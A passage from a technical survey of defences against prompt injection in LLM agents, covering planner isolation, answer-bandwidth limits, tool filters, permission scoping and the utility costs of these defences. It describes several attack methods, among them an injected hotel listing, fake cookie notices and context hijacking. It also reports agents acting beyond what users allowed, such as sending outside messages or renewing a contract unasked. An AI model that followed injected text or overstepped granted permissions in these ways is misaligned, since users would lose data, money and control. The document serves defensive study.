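Consulting the planner at every step also uses many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history before each action. Costa and colleagues say they had not optimised FIDES for efficiency.

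### How much a short answer can carry

A planner that receives no information from untrusted text can't adapt to it. FIDES therefore lets the reading model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. A policy can allow the planner to act after receiving such an answer, because a yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any fixed set of answers. Let $Z$ be the text the attacker writes and $A$ the reader's answer, chosen from $k$ options. Then

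$$I(Z;A) \le H(A) \le \log_2 k.$$

Here $I(Z;A)$ is the information the answer carries about the attacker's text, and $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before it arrives, which is greatest when all $k$ options are equally likely.

| Form of the answer | Number of possible answers | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| An age from 0 to 120 | 121 | 6.9 |
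| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 |
| 100 free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | $50{,}000^{100}$ | about 1,560 |

A fixed set of options limits how many different messages an attacker can get to the planner. With eight options, a developer can test how the planner responds to each before deploying the agent. This wouldn't be possible if the planner received free-form paragraphs, because there are too many to test, and some will be injections.

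The limit applies to each answer separately, so the total information passed grows with the number of questions. Ten answers, each chosen from eight options, carry up to 30 bits, enough to encode an account number if a program assembled one from them. The limit also doesn't cap the damage an answer can do. The answer to "Is this invoice genuine?" is a single bit, but it can trigger the whole payment.

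Text that bypasses the planner isn't limited either. A summary stored in a variable adds nothing to the planner's context, but all 1,560 bits of it can still reach the recipient, and it could contain a false claim or a new injection aimed at the recipient's own assistant.

The program has to enforce the format, since an attacker may control the reader. Costa and colleagues propose constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any token outside the permitted answers. They left it out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the results above provide little evidence of how well narrow answers work in practice.

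### Choosing a design for the application

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share one rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
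| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each document and gives a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about one document |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Falsify the values in the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, including those that select a branch |
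| Context minimisation | The program turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt | Influence the query |

The last design guards against injections in the user's own prompt, which the user may have copied from a malicious page.

The paper illustrates the second design with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to e-mail Doe's address. An injection in a calendar entry can change the message but can't send it to anyone else. However, a short list of tools can still be unsafe. An assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could be led to find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

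A restricted format can also leave room for an injected instruction. For programming agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a reader convert outside documentation into a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. They say an injection would be unlikely to survive if the format is strict enough. But the method name `delete_all_tests_before_commit` is exactly 30 characters long, and an agent could take it as advice.

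They doubt that agents built to do anything a user asks can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They mainly recommend building agents for particular applications, where the developer can decide in advance which actions and answers are needed.

### The injected hotel listing

One of the paper's case studies is a booking assistant that reads a hotel description containing the words "always book this hotel". In the recommended design, the assistant first fixes a plan to search for hotels, have a separate model rate each one, and book the best. Suppose the model scores hotels from 1 to 10 and the best honest listing gets a 9. If the injected text causes the model to give its hotel a 10, the program books that hotel. The attacker wins the booking without breaking any of the guarantees, since every tool call was in the plan and the false score carried at most 3.3 bits of information.

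AgentDojo includes a similar attack, in which the injected text is an instruction to praise a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues do not count this as an injection that FIDES should stop, because it neither changes the agent's tool calls nor leaks private data. They say the program can mark such text as untrusted or refuse to show it, though showing only trusted text could make the agent much less useful. Marking may not help much here either, since nearly everything in a travel recommendation comes from hotels and strangers' reviews and would carry the same mark.

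Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a different reply when discussing product reviews and résumés. They argue that an attacker could get the same boost by writing a good review, and that if a separate model reads each review, an injection can't affect how the agent rates other products. The second point is a real advantage, because if one model compared all 20 hotels, an injection in one listing could determine the winner and also discredit the rivals. The first point is only partly convincing. A flattering description still has to compete with other flattering descriptions, and the reading model can weigh it against the price or the location, whereas an injection could get the top score for a listing that openly describes a bad room.

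The plan can reduce this risk by using the reader for fewer decisions. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to book the Le Marais Boutique hotel if its rating is above 4. The reader receives the hotel's ratings and reviews and returns only "true" to the planner. An injection in a review could make the reader return "true" for a hotel rated 2. If the booking site supplied the rating as a separate number, the program could compare it with 4 directly, without a model having to read the reviews.

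Foerster and colleagues call the equivalent attack on agents that operate a computer screen "branch steering". Many of their agent's plans include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. The attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the model that views the screen returns the fake notice's position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the position against the page's code, which stopped the attack with one type of advertisement but not another. They also tried using a second model as a checker, but it couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without blocking legitimate work. Policies on tool calls are hard to apply because a click at a given position may close a notice or open a malicious site.

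### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks a fixed plan can handle. Let $D$ be the set of all the data the agent might find, and let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the data are $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Sending the three latest e-mails to a colleague is such a task. Completing the tasks due today on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

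Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most task failures under CaMeL to the model having to complete its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. In several runs, an agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones, which the program used when it should have stopped.

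A planner can try to anticipate more problems before it acts. Foerster and colleagues prompted theirs to write a check before each action and a fallback for each likely problem. On 60 computer tasks, this raised the share solved within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that didn't run.

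The paper's main claim is that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the isolated agent solved 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. Running five plans and keeping the best requires a way to tell which one worked, and on a real computer the failed attempts might already have changed something. However, the results depended more on the planner than on the model that viewed the screen, so stronger planners may narrow the gap.

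FIDES handles some of these tasks by restricting the reading model to narrow answers. To find out whether an e-mail asks for a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no, and it can pass the date and names to the calendar in a variable. The reading model can also choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. The planner must still know the possible actions beforehand.

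Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an e-mail and calendar assistant should rarely let untrusted text determine its actions, so a flexible enough plan would lose little. AgentDojo's office tasks support this, since only 5% of them depend on what the agent reads, but its banking and Slack tasks do not. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, and Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that isolation can also stop an agent from acting on a genuine approval.

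## Choosing tools and data before the task begins

A fixed plan fails when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. A looser approach limits only which tools and data the agent can use. The program chooses them based on the user's request, and the agent can then use them in any order.

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program or user should have only the access that the current job requires. If the program fails or an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited to what it could reach.

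### Permission to read and permission to act

The main reason to withhold read access from ordinary software is to keep something secret. Withholding it from an agent also matters because text the agent reads can change what it does. Removing a read permission can therefore block a source of hostile text, protect a secret, or both. Removing a permission to act doesn't make the agent harder to mislead, but it limits what an attacker gains by misleading it.

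The table applies this to the e-mail assistant.

| Permission removed | Closes a route for hostile text? | Protects a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages from unknown senders | Yes | Rarely |
| Read saved passwords | No | Yes |
| Read old messages | Yes, if strangers wrote some of them | Yes |
| Open links | Yes | Yes, because a web address can carry data out |
| Send messages | No | Yes, because data can't leave by e-mail |
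| Delete messages | No | No, but it keeps the messages safe |

When an agent opens a link, it can put private data into the address it requests, and the site's owner will see that data. A developer who sorts tools into "read" and "act" therefore has to count opening links as both.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent can read as well as what it can do. It gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it goes out, but by then the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and the record's contents may still leave by another permitted path.

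The same guide describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. Permissions that suit an agent's general role can therefore be too broad for a particular task.

### The tool filter

A tool filter narrows the permissions for each task. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model reads the user's request $u$ and the tool descriptions $D$, and picks the tools that the task needs:

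$$T_u = f(u, D).$$

The program removes every tool that isn't in $T_u$, the set chosen before the task begins. An attack that requires a set of tools $A$ can succeed only if every tool in $A$ is also in $T_u$.

The order matters because the filter $f$ is itself a language model. If it ran after the agent had read an e-mail, the e-mail would become part of its input, and an attacker could write in it that the task also requires the tool for sending messages. When the filter runs first, the attacker cannot influence which tools it selects, provided that the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

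Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter on AgentDojo in 2024. It uses a short prompt to get the names of the tools relevant to the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of recent e-mails, the filter can keep only the tool that reads them. With GPT-4o as the agent, it lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. In many cases it worked because the user's task only required reading, while the attacker's task required sending or changing something.

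In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so a tool filter can't help. Shavit (2026) reports in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* that attacks on the unprotected GPT-4o agent succeeded in 47.7% of all cases. If attacks succeeded at the same rate in the 17% and failed in the rest, they would succeed in about 8% of all cases, close to the 7.5% measured with the filter. This rough calculation suggests that the filter stopped nearly every attack it could have stopped and had little effect on the others.

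In November 2026, Shavit also recomputed the results of AgentDojo's built-in defences from the published logs of the same 2024 model. The percentages below cover 76 of the 97 user tasks.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 67.1 |
| Mark the start and end of tool output | 40.2 | 69.7 |
| Repeat the user's request | 25.4 | 82.9 |
| Injection detector | 7.9 | 42.1 |
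| Tool filter | 6.5 | 69.7 |

The detector stopped almost as many attacks as the filter but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a third. The filter's small gain in utility is well within the range of chance and is best read as no measurable change.

These figures come from tests of an old model against a single fixed attack. Even so, the filter should resist adaptive attacks better than a defence that has to recognise them, because rewording an injection can't restore a tool that the program removed before the agent read the injection. If the filter kept only the tools each task needed, even a perfect attack could succeed only in the 17% of cases where those tools are enough to carry it out.

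Debenedetti and colleagues name two other situations in which the filter fails. Sometimes the necessary tools can't be listed in advance, because the result of one call determines what the agent must do next. And if a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, an injection read during the first task could instruct the agent to wait for a later one that provides the tools the attack needs. AgentDojo doesn't test this second situation. Starting each task with an empty context would remove the injected instruction, unless the agent had saved it to memory.

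### Checking arguments and order as well

A tool filter permits or removes a whole tool. Shavit's own method also limits how the agent uses each one. Before any tool runs, a model reads the user's request and the tool list and writes what Shavit calls an intent graph. Each step in the graph lists the tools it allows. A step can also restrict a tool's arguments to values that the request determines, such as a named recipient, and require certain steps to come first. Ordinary code then checks every call against the graph, which takes about six millionths of a second.

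In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and requests their addresses and a summary. The event's description includes an injected instruction to e-mail an attacker, and the unprotected agent followed it. The check would have blocked that e-mail because the graph contains only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit compared three versions by replaying the logs. The table gives the share of attacks that reached their harmful step and the share of ordinary tasks in which the check blocked at least one call. In the last column, the check does not apply to tools that only read the user's own data.

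| What the code checks | Attack success (%) | Ordinary tasks blocked (%) | Blocked, own-data reads exempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6 | 16.2 | 8.8 |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3 | 16.2 | 8.8 |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Checking the order of steps disrupted the most legitimate work relative to the protection it added, because agents often do legitimate work in an order that isn't in the plan. Checking arguments appears to have no downside in this table, but it sends more calls for review. When both tools and arguments were checked and own-data reads were exempt, the check blocked or flagged at least one call in a quarter of ordinary tasks.

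Exempting reads did not change the attack success rate in any of the three versions. Shavit had sorted the 69 tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that change or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the web tool as well raised the attack success rate under the strictest version from 2.0% to 5.8%.

This supports treating reading and acting differently, but it is in tension with OpenAI's advice to limit both. The exemption assumes that a read does no harm unless a change or an outward message follows, and Shavit acknowledges that an attack that leaked data through reads alone would get past the defense. An exempt agent may also read more text from strangers than its task requires. The exemption therefore makes sense only where the developer has found and guarded every way for data to leave.

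A reasoning model can review the flagged calls. It receives the request, the graph and the earlier calls, but no tool output, so text in a document can't reach it directly. When reads were exempt, it released about a quarter of the remaining harmless calls and none of the more than 220 harmful ones.

The evidence doesn't yet justify preferring this method to the plain tool filter. Replaying a log overstates security because it assumes that an agent won't find another route when the program blocks a call. It also understates utility by counting every blocked task as a failure, although a live agent might adapt. GPT-5.2 wrote the graphs, while the logs came from a model two years older. No attack in the study targeted the method itself, and Shavit doesn't claim that it beats the tool filter. A live trial with GPT-5.2 as the agent didn't settle the question, because none of 20 attacks succeeded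 even without a defence. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

### Changing the tools at each step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe a way to handle tasks whose tools nobody can list in advance. Their program first sorts the tools by risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk, and tools that make lasting changes outside the agent are high risk. At each step, the agent proposes its next calls and the program responds in one of three ways:

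- If every call is low risk, all the low-risk tools stay available.
- If every call is high risk, only the proposed tools are available.
- If the agent mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools now and has to propose the others again later.

A second model must approve each high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress. On AgentDojo, the reported attack success rate is lower than with any of the benchmark's own defences, and the reported utility is higher than the unprotected agent's.

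Because of this flexibility, an agent that is already following an injected instruction and proposes only a payment will get the payment tool, and only the second model can then stop the payment. That model works from a summary that draws on the results of earlier tool calls, so an attacker's text can influence the summary. Shavit's reviewer avoids this by never seeing tool output, but it therefore can't check where an account number came from. The main results in *AgenTRIM* are for AgentDojo's standard attack message, so they are weak evidence about attacks written to manipulate the summary.

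### Fewer tools without an attacker

Removing tools can also help when an agent isn't under attack, because the descriptions of similar tools can distract the model. *How to Fix Your Context* reports two studies of this effect.

In the first paper, RAG-MCP, Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun gave DeepSeek-V3 growing lists of tools. Above about 30 tools, the descriptions began to overlap and the model confused them. Above 100, it almost always failed the test. When a search system selected fewer than 30 tools for each request, the model chose the right tool up to three times as often.

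The second study, *Less is More*, used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model failed a benchmark when given 46 tools and succeeded when given 19, although both lists fitted easily into its context window. The researchers then had a model describe the tools a task would probably need and searched the list for matches, which improved Llama's performance by 44%. The selection saved power and time even when it didn't improve the answers.

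Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the thresholds probably don't carry over to current models. The results may explain why utility stayed flat in the AgentDojo tests. No AgentDojo environment has more than 28 tools, which may be too few to confuse GPT-4o. An assistant connected to dozens of services would benefit more from having its tools narrowed down before the task.

### Dangerous combinations

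A filter checks tools one at a time, so it can miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that users should never give one agent the full trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the private data and sending it out.

The third ingredient, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. Any web request can do this, even one that loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients. Willison's example is a connector for the programming site GitHub that could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private projects, and propose code changes in public. Companies have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the way out, but they can't do this for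 users who combine tools from several makers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

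If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the rule with an e-mail assistant that receives spam with instructions to collect the inbox's contents and forward them to the sender. The table uses that example and adds the drawbacks for the user.

| Property dropped | What the operator changes | What happens to the attack | What the user gives up |
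|---|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only mail from trusted senders | The order never enters the context | Help with mail from anyone new, such as a plumber's first invoice |
| B | The assistant works in a test environment without real mail | The assistant may obey but has nothing worth stealing | Any help with real mail |
| C | The assistant sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | The assistant may collect the messages but can't send them to the attacker | Replies to new contacts without a check |

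Only the last version is still a useful e-mail assistant for most users. It also relies most on human attention, and Meta accepts that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The first version's security depends on which senders are trusted, and an attacker who takes over a trusted friend's account can still send text to the assistant.

An agent can change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with untrusted input (A) and external communication (C) so that it can search the web, then turns off communication before it gets access to internal systems. Communication has to stay off after that because the web text remains in the context. If it were turned back on, hostile text from the search could cause the agent to send private data out.

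In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected agent can do other harm. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can cause damage without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading of B answers the objection, but developers still have to decide which systems matter, which is often the difficult part.

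Meta supports the rule with hypothetical cases and hasn't published measurements of agents that follow it. The best evidence for it is that the alternatives fail. Willison points to *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences adaptively and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. All 12 defences try to make a model resist attacks or to detect them, rather than taking away tools or data. The rule doesn't prevent false statements, so an assistant that can't send anything can still tell the user the wrong amount due.

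### Showing only the personal data a task needs

Meta's property B treats private data as a single block, but most tasks need only part of it. Booking a table requires a name and phone number, but not a medical history. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) built AirGapAgent, an agent that receives only the data relevant to its task.

The paper studies an agent that deals with an outside party on the user's behalf. In an attack called context hijacking, that party invents a situation in which sharing the user's information would be reasonable. In one example, a restaurant asks for the user's age, claims that aliens are invading, and pleads with the agent to answer truthfully to save the Earth. The model concluded that saving the Earth justified revealing the user's age.

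AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. With $t$ for the user's task, $U$ for all the user's data and $q$ for the outsider's message, the first model chooses a subset of the data and the second writes the answer:

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min}).$$

The first step doesn't use the message $q$, so nothing the outsider writes can enlarge $U_{\min}$. A successful hijacking can extract only what is already in $U_{\min}$.

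The researchers tested this with 20 invented people, asking about one item of personal data at a time. The privacy score is the percentage of inappropriate requests that the agent withstood, and the utility score is the percentage of appropriate requests that it answered correctly. The table covers the easier part of the test.

| Model | Privacy, ordinary agent: normal → hijacked | Privacy, AirGapAgent: normal → hijacked | Utility when hijacked: ordinary / AirGapAgent |
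|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4 → 45.2 | 97.2 → 96.7 | 98.2 / 87.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7 → 37.6 | 97.6 → 92.0 | 98.7 / 81.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93.8 → 31.4 | 97.0 → 86.8 | 100.0 / 88.9 |
| Mistral Large | 88.9 → 34.8 | 95.7 → 90.9 | 96.4 / 89.6 |

The paper's abstract calls the attack "ineffective" against AirGapAgent, which is true of Gemini Ultra, but GPT-4 still lost ten points. This is probably because the first model sometimes let through data that the task didn't need. The second model would normally have refused to share that data, but the hijacking removed this protection.

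Utility fell because the first model also withheld some data that the task needed. In those cases, the agent can ask the user to release one more item, for instance when a doctor wants to know about habits that the task didn't mention. The user then has to judge whether the request is legitimate, but only for these exceptions.

The method also protects privacy less well when the user states the task vaguely. When the researchers gave the first model only a general area, such as "recommendations", instead of the full task, the average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%.

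Withholding a field achieves little if the agent has other data that reveal it. For example, an email address in the form firstname.lastname gives away a name and often suggests a gender. It's also debatable which data are appropriate to share. Gemini Ultra, which wrote the reference labels, labelled holiday preferences as suitable for a job interview on the grounds that an employer has to plan shifts. Using its labels as the reference also probably favours it in the results. All the models tested are now obsolete, and each test was a single question and answer.

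### Tools with misleading descriptions

Tool filters rely on tool descriptions, which attackers can write. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) studies malicious tools that a developer installs because they look useful. The attacker describes the tool as meant for use with a popular one, so an agent that uses the popular tool will tend to call the malicious one as well.

In one example, a malicious tool targets a YouTube search tool whose input must be a comma-separated list. The malicious tool offers to prepare the list and does so correctly, except that when someone searches for a certain political candidate, it changes the search to look for scandals. Another tool offers to check a location before a search for the nearest airport, and requests the user's current address to do so.

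The researchers generated such companions automatically for 66 real tools from two large collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For 50 of the 66, the agent called the malicious tool in at least one of five trials. They then repeated the attacks on ten tools with several defences in place. The table shows how often the agent called the malicious tool, in per cent.

| Defence | Malicious tool placed before the real one | Malicious tool placed after it |
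|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| Tool filter | 67.4 | 56.5 |
| Check on data passed to tools, modelled on AirGapAgent | 65.6 | 74.3 |

Li and colleagues describe the tool filter as the most effective defence they tested, but most attacks still worked. The test covered ten tools with five attempts at each, so differences of this size could be partly chance. When a sentence calling the malicious tool "necessary" was added to its description, attacks succeeded about as often as they did without the filter.

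The filter also removed tools that the agent needed. When a user asked for stock prices, it discarded the general search engine along with the malicious tool, probably because the question didn't seem to require a search engine. A filter that judges tools by their descriptions can therefore both keep a tool whose description exaggerates its usefulness and drop a needed one whose description is too general.

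The data check did no better, because the malicious tools requested information that fitted the task. This result is weaker evidence against AirGapAgent itself, which withholds data before the agent starts. The version in *Les Dissonances* gave the agent all the data and checked only what it passed to each tool.

These results show that the guarantee $T_u = f(u, D)$ holds only if an attacker can't write any part of $D$. Some malicious tools load their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so a developer who read the description before installing the tool may have approved different text. An operator could reduce the risk by storing a reviewed copy of each description and giving the filter only that copy. This wouldn't help if the tool returned false results.

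Even when every tool works as intended, a filter can't stop an attacker from using forged data to redirect a payment that the task requires, so the program still has to check who receives the money.

### Restricted modes in products

Some products let users withhold access from an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent can browse and act without the user's credentials. This mode removes Meta's property B, access to sensitive systems or private data, but the agent can still read hostile pages. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could fill in a public form but couldn't open the user's mail. Willison reports that OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode for any task that doesn't require the user's accounts.

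Stuckey advised using the logged-in mode for narrow tasks, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, on very trusted sites. This limits untrusted input by restricting where the agent goes. The protection depends on users following the advice, and Willison considers it unfair to leave such decisions to them. Even on trusted sites, it is hard to keep strangers' text away from the agent, since many publish reviews and comments.

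Atlas also has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites. It requires the user to keep the page open and pauses the agent if the user looks at something else, but it withholds nothing from the agent. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site shortly after launch, the agent kept working while he used another program.

Companies that deploy agents can set narrower limits than these modes offer. OpenAI advises them to issue credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one service, and to keep passwords and keys out of the agent's context. An injection can't make an agent reveal a password it has never read. The guide's example is a coding agent that can fix a bug and open a draft for review but has no permission to merge the change. If a file in the project contains an instruction to disable a security test, the agent might propose that change, but the project's rules should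 block it before it reaches production.

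## When withholding information makes an agent worse

An agent needs information both to do its task and to recognise requests it should refuse. If masking removes a file that a coding agent still needs, the agent can usually notice and reopen the file. But an agent that has lost the record of what its user allowed may not notice, and may do something the user never agreed to.

### What earlier requests show about permission

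To measure how much this record matters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in e-mail, programming, project management and finance. In each one, a user lets an assistant act on certain requests from one colleague without checking first. For example, a campaign manager tells the assistant it can create or update tasks when Lena asks. Lena then sends one to ten ordinary requests, such as moving a task to "In Review", and the assistant carries them out. Finally, she asks it to give a task high priority. The researchers count this as outside the permission, so the assistant should ask the manager first.

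Each model received the final request both with and without the ordinary requests before it. The manager's permission was in the context in both cases. The table shows how often the models carried out an out-of-scope final request.

| Model | Without earlier requests (%) | With earlier requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

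The longer history made the models more selective, rather than less willing or able to act in general. When the researchers replaced the final request with one that the user had allowed, the models carried out 91.6% to 95.0% of these requests without the history and 93.0% to 94.0% with it.

The scenarios weren't built to produce this result. The prompt that generated them describes the opposite danger, that an agent which has acted alone several times will start to act alone on other things too. Some labels are debatable. In 82 scenarios the final request differed only slightly from the permitted ones, and a reasonable assistant might think that permission to update tasks covers changing their priority. In another 129 the request was for a plainly more serious action, such as deleting something or leaking data.

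It isn't clear how the history helps. The earlier requests may show the model what the user had in mind, or the model may just be copying the tools it has already used for that colleague. If it is copying, observation masking may be enough, because it keeps the agent's past actions. A fresh session removes everything, and a summary might reduce ten requests to "handles tasks for Lena", which is broader than what the manager allowed. The study removed the whole history and did not test masking or summaries.

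A second experiment added information instead of removing it. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's e-mail made two requests, one that the user had allowed and one that involved writing to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had added a sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

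Keeping more history is also risky. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who can influence early interactions may shape what the agent treats as normal and exploit that later. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the user's instructions and the agent's actions longer than text from strangers.

### Useful instructions beside useless ones

External text can also contain an instruction that the agent needs to complete its task. In the *AgentDyn* tests, detectors that discard whole tool results did badly on such tasks. The tests left open whether a sanitizer that deletes only the offending sentence would do better. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested several such sanitizers.

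The study adapts 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line. Each request omits a detail that the agent needs. The detail appears instead in a file or a command's output that the agent will probably come across, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. The missing detail is which file is damaged and how many records there should be, and the unrelated instruction is to save the computer's kernel version to a file.

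Without any defence, GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks after seeing the useful note, counting only tasks it could solve when given the full request. But it ignored only 27% of the unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% of the tasks and ignored 94% of the instructions. A model can therefore learn to use a useful note while ignoring an unrelated instruction, but being good at the task doesn't guarantee this.

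Six defences against prompt injection, tested on three weaker models, all made the agents follow fewer unrelated instructions but also complete fewer tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, one sanitizer cut the share of unrelated instructions followed from 65% to 3%, but it also deleted the useful notes, which cut the share of tasks completed from 36% to 1%. A defence called Task Shield did much better with that model, cutting unrelated instructions followed to 7% and tasks completed only to 33%, but not with the other two.

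These tasks are close to the hardest possible for a sanitizer, because the researchers removed details until a strong model could no longer succeed without the note. The unrelated instructions were also harmless, so the test doesn't measure security directly. But it does show that a sanitizer can look nearly perfect on a benchmark whose tasks need no outside instructions and still be almost useless on tasks that need them.

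The same is true of tool filters. On AgentDojo, choosing the tools in advance had no measurable effect on utility. On *AgentDyn*, where the agent discovers some of its steps along the way, Li and colleagues found that the filter lowered GPT-4o's utility without attack from 53.3% to 8.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60.0% to 1.7%, because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but turned out to be necessary. CaMeL, which fixes its plan even more tightly, completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan, so its results are weak evidence about work in which such changes are routine.

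### Models trained to distrust tool output

A developer can also leave the text in place and train the model to give it less weight. The model still reads everything, but it may stop using information it needs.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. They gave both models about 4,300 e-mails containing injections written by people, and asked for summaries with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any injections, but the original model flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. When SecAlign doesn't flag an attack, the user is no worse off in the short run, but loses the chance to block the sender or warn colleagues. The test covered only e-mails with injections, so it didn't measure whether the original model also raised more false alarms.

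SecAlign didn't become more cautious in general. In another test, the user asked only for a summary of an e-mail, which mentioned that the assistant could send a reply. The assistant should have sent nothing, but the original model replied about half the time, and SecAlign did so more than 85% of the time. SecAlign seems to have learned to ignore text that looks like a typical injection, rather than learning whose permission counts.

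Dhouib and colleagues also describe how a model trained against injections can fail to act on useful information from tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool reports that it has e-mailed a verification code. The original model reads the code from the inbox and finishes the job. The trained model stops and asks the user for the code, although it was instructed to complete the task without help. In other examples, the trained model doesn't act on an error message that gives the correct record to use, or on a service's request to try again with a newer version.

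Across 11 such tasks and two base models, the untrained models completed every task, those trained with SecAlign++ left six unfinished, and those given ordinary fine-tuning left all 11 unfinished. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem and say they don't know how common it is in practice. They attribute it to the training, which penalises a model for following bad instructions in tool output but rarely rewards it for following good ones, so a model can easily score well by ignoring both.

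RAISED, their own method, tries to correct this imbalance in three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks with working tools and solves them. Many of these tasks require the model to act on something a tool result says.
2. The same copy writes injections to insert into the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
3. A second copy learns to make the same predictions on the injected text as the frozen copy made on the clean text.

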